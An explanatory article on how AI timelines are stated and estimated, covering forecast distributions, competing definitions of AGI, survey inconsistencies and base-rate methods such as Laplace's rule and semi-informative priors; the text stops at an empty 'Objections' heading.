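# What AI timelines measure and how they are estimated

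## What an AI timeline states

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will first pass a stated threshold. The threshold is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but forecasters define AGI differently, and some prefer a narrower event such as the full automation of programming. Interest in these forecasts has grown as the predicted dates have come closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved within five years from the middle of the century toward the near term. The philosopher Toby Ord reports in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, fell from about 50 years to about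 five over a similar period.

Most careful forecasters give a timeline as a probability distribution over dates, because a single year would leave out most of what they think. The distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty and is not a measurement of the world. Two people with the same evidence can hold very different distributions.

For example, in August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published dates for the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it. All three worked with the same model, but their forecasts differed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of it arriving by November 2027, Brendan Halstead by January 2029 and Eli Lifland by January 2030. The dates by which they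 were 90% sure it would arrive were much further apart: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

A distribution from a computer model also depends on judgement. The modeller gives each uncertain quantity a range, the computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the spread of resulting dates becomes the forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the group's model, says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's values, the median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland then moved it to mid-2032 by judgement, mainly to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model.

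### Reading one distribution

If T is the unknown date of the event, the cumulative distribution F(t) is the probability that T is on or before the date t. Its curve starts near zero on the left and never falls.

Halstead's forecast of August 2026 gives enough points to sketch one. The curve stands at 10% in January 2027 and at 50% in January 2029. A year later it has reached 60%. Then it flattens: 80% in January 2035, and 90% only in January 2050. (The group brought its dates forward in November 2026, so the curve serves here as an illustration.)

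The median, the date at which the curve crosses 50%, is January 2029. The 10% and 90% dates are 23 years apart and enclose an 80% interval, so Halstead gives a 20% chance to a date outside that interval.

The mode, the most likely year, is the year in which the curve rises most. Between January 2027 and January 2029 it rises 40 percentage points, or 20 a year on average. It rises 10 points in 2029, about four a year from 2030 to 2034, and less than one a year after that. So the mode must be 2027 or 2028, both before the median.

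The curve need not reach 100%. If it levels off at 95%, the remaining 5% is the chance that the event never happens. Forecasters seldom publish that number separately. Halstead's 10% for the period after January 2050 combines the chance that the event happens very late with the chance that it never happens. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that there was perhaps a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050, so his probability that it never arrives can be at most about 6%. A forecaster who thought the event more likely than not to never happen would have no median date to report.

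### Why the most likely year comes before the median

AI timelines are nearly always skewed to the right, with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates. The event cannot happen before today, but it could happen decades after the peak. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained the skew by treating a forecast as a series of steps. A step that goes well can save at most the time planned for it, while one that goes badly can take many times as long as planned.

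In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and the mode equals the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ measures the spread. With a median wait of four years and σ = 0.6, the mode is about 2.8 years, or 1.2 years earlier than the median. The chance that the event has happened by then is 27%.

Real forecasts look similar, with fatter tails. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo published a distribution for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the Forethought essay, Ord reads the distribution as peaking in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for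 everything later. No single year conveys this spread, and Ord suspects that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Something similar happened with the group's best-known work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which an AI company automates its own research and, during 2027, reaches superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When drafting began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the story set in 2027. For most of the team, that year was still at or near the mode, and Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it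 more engaging, described it at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that things would go as fast or faster in about one case out of five.

Many news outlets nevertheless reported the title as a precise prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". After the group released its new model in December, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror mistakenly compared the old modal year with the date on the model's website. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that this date was the model's output with every parameter set to its median value. It was not a mode, and it can differ a good deal from the median of all the runs. The website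 also used Lifland's parameters by default, but the articles treated the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a change of two to three years that looks larger when counted from 2027.

Regardless of the year chosen, a month-by-month story made up of the most likely steps can be rather unlikely as a whole, and it usually runs too smoothly. In Lifland's example from the AXRP interview, some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the likelier outcome will never include one, although the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

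### Forecasts with a condition attached

Some timelines are forecasts of what will happen, accounting for laws, wars and voluntary pauses. Others give the date expected if nobody deliberately slows development. The two can differ by years, and forecasters have often not said which they mean.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed no slowdowns. Lifland and colleagues then decided that their dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this was more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is.

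In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) kept the condition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the same post, they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of development. This is consistent with their forecast because the condition separates their estimate of what is technically possible from the odds that anyone takes their advice.

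If governments do step in, however, nobody can fairly score a forecast that assumed they wouldn't. People planning for what will actually happen also need to account for possible intervention. Oscar did this in December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, with the help of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel estimated how likely deliberate pacing, mandatory or voluntary, was to delay TED-AI by at least one, six, 12 and 24 months, and put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19%. Combining these probabilities with the November forecasts made the median for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

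The principle behind such an adjustment is simple. If F₀ is the curve without a slowdown and p(d) is the probability of a delay of length d, then the unconditional curve is

F(t) = Σ p(d) · F₀(t − d),

a weighted average of copies of the original curve, each shifted to the right by one possible delay. The formula works only if a delay is equally likely whether AI is coming soon or late, and Oscar states that assumption openly. It may well be false. A threshold only months away leaves legislators little time to act, although it might also alarm them into acting.

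Other conditions besides a slowdown are worth attaching to a forecast. Sarma and colleagues would like to see forecasts under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. They argue that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### The date and what follows it

An AI timeline covers only the period up to its threshold. How fast AI improves after that, which researchers call takeoff, is a separate forecast. Two people can agree that the Automated Coder will arrive in 2030 and still disagree about whether superintelligence will follow within months or after decades.

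In *AI 2027* that stretch takes about a year. Lifland's December 2025 forecast was much more spread out, with a 30% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder in under a year and a 60% chance that it does so in under three. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* focuses on the period after AI has taken over AI research, and gives a roughly 60% chance that software progress then keeps accelerating, at least for a while.

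The date and the speed may still be connected. In the AI Futures Project's model, runs with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because the parameters that make automation powerful before the threshold also make it powerful afterwards. Kokotajlo is not convinced of this link. He reasons in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that if the threshold comes late, vast amounts of computing hardware will have accumulated by then, so progress could be extremely fast once the right methods exist.

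### Compute, algorithms and benchmarks

Most methods of estimating a date rely on a few technical quantities. "Compute" loosely means processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Training compute is defined more exactly, as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many.

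Developers also find better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. If a new training method reaches an old model's level of ability with a third of the operations, its compute efficiency gain is three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers often multiply this gain by training compute to get effective compute. If a company quadruples its training compute and adopts the new method, its effective compute grows twelvefold, because the old method would need 12 times the company's original compute to get the same result. According to the Forethought study of takeoff, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

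This arithmetic requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OSWorld, for instance, consists of basic computer tasks, and a skilled non-expert scores around 70% on it. A benchmark score is only a proxy for usefulness in real work, and it does not stay informative for long. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

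### Who acts on timelines

People make decisions that depend on AI timelines even if they never write one down. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland gives the example of law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over a career. Someone who would regret the degree only if AGI arrived before they graduated could reasonably enrol if they thought the chance of that was 10%, but enrolling would be harder to justify at 60%.

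Ord applies similar arithmetic to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He sees about a 20% chance that transformative AI, by which he means AI that brings civilisation-scale changes, will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He concludes that people working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, even though governments and the wider world prepare too little for an early arrival.

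Sarma and colleagues recommend that public officials treat forecasts much as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would be grave, without first agreeing on its probability. The review suggests deciding in advance which observations should trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. It also notes that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may still act differently, since a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

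People may need forecasts of different events. Ord chose his threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be disrupted. A student deciding whether to become a programmer would find it more useful to know when the Automated Coder will arrive.

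## Choosing the event whose date is forecast

A forecaster has to choose an event before estimating its date. This choice can change the estimate more than anything done afterwards. In one survey of AI researchers, two wordings of nearly the same question produced median dates 69 years apart. The choice also affects policy. In 2024 wargames cited by Sarma and colleagues, players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

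### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the possible events into three stages. The first is capability, when some AI system has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products include that ability. The third is transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

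Nobody knows how long the gaps between these stages will be. American factories had used electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable AI might help companies deploy it. Still, many people expect a delay. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with a usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%.

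Which stage to forecast depends on the decision the forecast will inform. A dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it, so people writing safety rules need a forecast of when it will first exist. Governments can plan retraining for workers around economic effects, which appear later and more gradually.

### The main definitions

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and asked about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built to do the whole job in any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both events, respondents were told to consider when such machines would be feasible, not when they would be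 adopted, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), used the name HLMI for a less capable machine, one that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Its respondents' median date was between 2040 and 2050. Grace's 2022 survey gave a later date, 2060, but it asked about every task and also required machines to be cheaper, so the later date need not mean that forecasts had moved back.

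Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster, or that AI automates a substantial share of cognitive work. A scenario can meet one of these tests and fail the other. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. That would probably meet the automation test, but it falls short of the growth test, which requires 20% a year if normal growth is 2%.

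Metaculus has a more concrete question, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened and which had drawn about 1,800 forecasters by October 2025. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists the four things that a single AI system must be able to do:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it as a machine;
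- control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of expert knowledge;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem.

The system has to be integrated enough to, for example, name the parts of the car while assembling it, so a collection of specialised programs would not count.

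The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so unlike HLMI it can be more expensive than a person. A footnote to the post describes the threshold as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard of skill with no limit on cost.

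Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the fullest description, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who summarises it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The company could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

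The forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) have mostly given up the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. To make these precise enough for a computer model, they imagine dropping the AI into the present day:

- An Automated Coder, working without people, would get as much coding done at a leading AI company as its human coders would without AI. It may use 5% of the company's computing power.
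- A Superhuman AI Researcher also meets the test for an Automated Coder. With 1% of the computing power, its research taste, meaning its judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, would match that of a human research staff who were all as skilled as the company's best researcher.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but half of the country's AI computing power must be enough for any 10% of them.

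Comparing AI with what human workers produce today keeps the milestone fixed. Workers will get more done as their AI tools improve, so a milestone defined by their future output would keep getting harder to reach.

### Why "all tasks" came before "all occupations"

In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. These estimates are now old, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a report on a newer survey, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". But the gap between the two dates still matters because it seems logically impossible.

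An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job. So full automation of labour should be feasible no later than HLMI. More generally, if event A cannot happen unless event B has happened, then

F_B(t) ≥ F_A(t)

for every date t, because any future in which A has happened by then is one in which B has happened too. The survey's curves for tasks and occupations break this rule. They also did so in 2016 and in 2022, when the medians were 2060 and 2164, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

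*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap was already present in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of arrival, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. When they were asked for the probability of arrival within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The questions about tasks and occupations went to separate groups of 1,714 and 774 people, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

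Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when machines would actually replace workers. This mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires "economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after AI had become better at every task. The instructions excluded that case too, but respondents may have paid little attention to them.

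Other answers in the survey count against another possible explanation, that "occupation" made people think of plumbers and "task" made them think of desk work. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years (around 2040), earlier than their date for HLMI. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Apart from healthcare, physical work is not the obvious obstacle to automating these jobs.

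The order of the questions may have had a larger effect. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an especially difficult job. The HLMI group was not prompted to think about hard cases. That group was also told to assume no major disruption to science, but the other group would have had to expect an extraordinarily long disruption for this to explain most of the 69-year gap.

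Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Inconsistent answers probably explain a good part of it, since the same respondents' dates also depended on wording in another way. Respondents who were asked to give a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

To reconcile the two forecasts, Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for pooling is that readers otherwise tend to pick the earlier date. Of seven papers that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI figure and none gave only the figure for occupations. Pooling makes selective quotation harder, but 2073 is still a compromise between two inconsistent answers.

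### Deciding whether the event has happened

A forecast can be scored only if people can later agree on whether the event took place. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which leaves open what counts as valuable and how much is "most". Even a much narrower prediction can be hard to settle. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI had proved dozens of theorems, Cotra decided the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found it "a bit more ambiguous" (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

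In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt tries to make "powerful AI" testable. He infers from Amodei's description that such AI could automate virtually all AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge the AI research part fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait longer if a company doesn't release its best model.

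Metaculus's checklist avoids much of this vagueness, but a system could pass it without being what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities and matters little for remote work, and too lax because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. Developers can also train for published tests, and one good demonstration with the model car is enough. Traders in a very small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not deserve the name AGI.

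The question can also close without a demonstration of all four abilities. A "confident credible statement" from the developers would be enough, although they have commercial reasons to make one. A majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses would also be enough.

The Automated Coder is usually defined by whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers or give up AI for coding. A model trained to do well on benchmarks would meet this definition only if it was also useful. However, outsiders cannot observe the company's preference, and a company may keep its engineers because of labour law. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog proposed watching for the point when spending on AI approaches spending on engineers' salaries. Readers also complained that "virtually all cognitive tasks", in the definition of TED-AI, means little unless "virtually"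 is defined. The version that specifies 95% of remote jobs gives a number, but nobody will run the experiment needed to test it.

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to people. Its AGI question is about the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. A forecaster then has to predict the panel as well as AI. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates the problem with another LEAP question, on whether AI progress by 2030 will be "rapid". Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The forecaster also thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would wrongly report it 20% of the time if progress were slow. The probability that the panel reports rapid progress is then

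0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36,

which is well above the forecaster's own 23%.

The institute had asked forecasters what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", but its report presented the average answer as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. The institute corrected the text but defended the method, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas a panel vote gives researchers a result to score forecasts against. titotal suggests asking forecasters for both their own belief and a prediction of the vote.

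The AGI question does ask for a probability, but the answer also depends on how often the expert expects the panel to be wrong. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that expert expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time, whether or not AGI existed, the expert's own probability of AGI would be 87.5%.

### Matching two forecasts

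Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI was 2030. In April and May, the LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Some of the 20-year difference might be due to the different definitions, so both dates are worth adjusting until they refer to roughly the same event.

The LEAP date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For an unconditional median, one needs the date at which the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. (This treats the panel's median answers as if they came from one person.)

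Kokotajlo's date may not account for deliberate slowdowns, but LEAP's panellists had no reason to ignore them. The Swift Centre panel's estimates imply a delay of seven to nine months. LEAP's definition also requires a commercial release, a limited price and recognition by a majority of the panel. Allowing three years for all these differences is a guess, but probably a generous one, because LEAP's definition requires less skill than TED-AI's.

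| Adjustment | Kokotajlo | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2030 | 2050 |
| Include the chance of no AGI before 2100 | 2030 | about 2057 |
| Allow for deliberate slowdowns | about 2031 | about 2057 |
| Add three years for release, price and recognition | about 2034 | about 2057 |

When the same definition is applied to both forecasts, the gap between Kokotajlo and the experts grows from 20 years to about 23, so most of their disagreement must be about AI itself.

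Not every pair of forecasts can be compared this way. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of AGI by 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. The rule F_B(t) ≥ F_A(t) does not apply here because neither event implies the other. An AI could pass Metaculus's four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs, and an AI that did every desk job well might fail to build the model car. To compare the two forecasts, someone would have to ask the same people about both events.

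Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement over timelines but far from all. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Greenblatt, for example, took Anthropic's prediction to mean that powerful AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027. In late 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of the same event by the same date at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends suggested.

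*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

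The question about people's own work refers to a somewhat different event for each respondent, since a programmer at an AI company and a nurse have very different jobs to automate. But the groups also differed widely on a question that does not depend on the respondent's job. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

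## Estimating from base rates

With the base-rate method, forecasters estimate a starting probability from how often comparable projects succeed and how long AI research has gone on without success. They leave out current AI systems at this stage because people who disagree about what AI will be able to do by 2030 often interpret the same systems differently. They can then adjust the probability for everything else.

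Tom Davidson developed a detailed version of this method in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI still does not exist. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

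### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Treat each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, θ, and suppose that at the outset every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given θ, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. After n failures, Bayes' rule weights each value of θ by that probability, so low values gain and high values lose. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of θ:

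∫θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ / ∫(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2).

However, the rule gives 1/2 when n = 0. Someone who used it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99% without any change in AI itself.

Davidson gives other examples in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. After a second country acquired nuclear weapons in 1949, the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950. It would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The rule doesn't account for the good reasons people had to expect neither. The error shrinks as the years pass but does not disappear. Davidson accepts the unmodified rule only where the length of the record is the main evidence, as it may be when estimating how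 long Christianity will last.

### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's formula can be read as adding two imaginary observations to the record. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* describes them as one virtual success and one virtual failure. Davidson keeps the idea but changes the numbers. Let p be the probability of success in the first trial and v the number of virtual successes. For successes to make up a share p of the imaginary record, it must contain v/p observations in total. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

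v / (v/p + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where v = 1 and p = 1/2. A lower p represents the prior knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Estimating p from evidence also removes the problem with months and years, because the estimate will be much smaller for a month than for a year.

The number of virtual successes, v, sets how quickly failure changes the estimate. Suppose p, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100, and 50 years pass without success. The annual chance falls to 1/150 if v = 1, only to 1/105 if v = 10, and to 1/600 if v = 0.1. Davidson finds the last two results unreasonable and prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. Choosing v = 1 also makes p easier to interpret. For example, if p is 1/300, there is a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years.

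The count of trials should start at the point before which failure is weak evidence about the chance of success, and Davidson mostly uses 1956. A trial can be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing.

### Reference classes for AGI

The result depends mostly on p, which no one can observe. Davidson estimates p from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the project in some respect.

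Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, Davidson's conservative estimate is only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which means p = 1/300. An optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which means p is about 1/50.

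Technologies that transform work and society suggest an upper limit on p. If history contains two developments on that scale, and their chance in any year rises with the pace of technological progress, p should be below 1/130. Applying the method to other fields gives another upper limit. Davidson supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. He expects fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive in a decade, so a p above 1/100 would be too high.

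Mathematics has the best data but resembles AGI least. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. That rate is based on the work of human mathematicians, and AI has since proved dozens of theorems, so the rate may no longer hold even for mathematics.

Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, but calls all of these arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusion.

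### A worked example

Set v = 1. The chance that next year fails too is (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row cancels nearly every term and leaves (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

If each year from 1956 to 2026 counts as a failure, there are 71 failures. With p = 1/300, the formula gives a probability of 10/(300 + 71 + 9), or about 2.6%, for the ten years from 2027 to 2036. With Laplace's p = 1/2, the probability is 10/82, or about 12%.

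The next table repeats the calculation for other values of p and for a start date of 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer with processing power comparable to the brain's.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 (71 failures) | Start in 2000 (27 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 26% |
| 1/50 | 7.7% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
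| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters a good deal when p is high and hardly at all when p is low. Someone who began with p = 1/300 would have given 71 straight failures an 81% probability, so seeing them lowers the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/371.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI are strong evidence against the view that success would come quickly, but they are not enough to reduce a moderate estimate to almost nothing. The common argument that AGI must be very far away because people have failed for so long therefore overstates this evidence. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade below 1% must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries, or must be relying on other evidence.

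### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries a second definition of a trial, a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done. A percentage suits the problem because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs. It also fits a standard economic model in which each 1% increase in research raises technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

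A field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research, judging by the number of published papers, had been growing by about 11%, so one year of it contains as many trials as two and a half years of growth at 4.3%. Davidson's 64 failures up to 2020 become 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 trials. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. If AI research keeps growing at 11%, the same adjustment raises the chance in the example for 2027 to 2036 from 2.6% to about 5%. The chance roughly doubles, rather than rising two and a half times, because the adjustment also increases the number of past failures.

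A trial can also be a 1% increase in the largest amount of training compute used so far. To compare compute with research, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which better algorithms halved the compute needed about five and a half times over seven years. Total AI research had roughly doubled in that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 7% if the most expensive training run by that date cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Including estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution brought the central compute-based estimate to 15%.

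The $100 million case now looks too conservative. It implied that training compute would grow about 2,200-fold between GPT-3's release in 2020 and 2036. More than half of the 1% increases that make up that growth had already occurred by the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

For an overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the absence of AGI. If one version gave a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another gave 25%, equal initial weights would become two-thirds for the first and one-third for the second. The resulting 2021 estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure was 1% with cautious inputs and 18% with aggressive ones.

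### Objections

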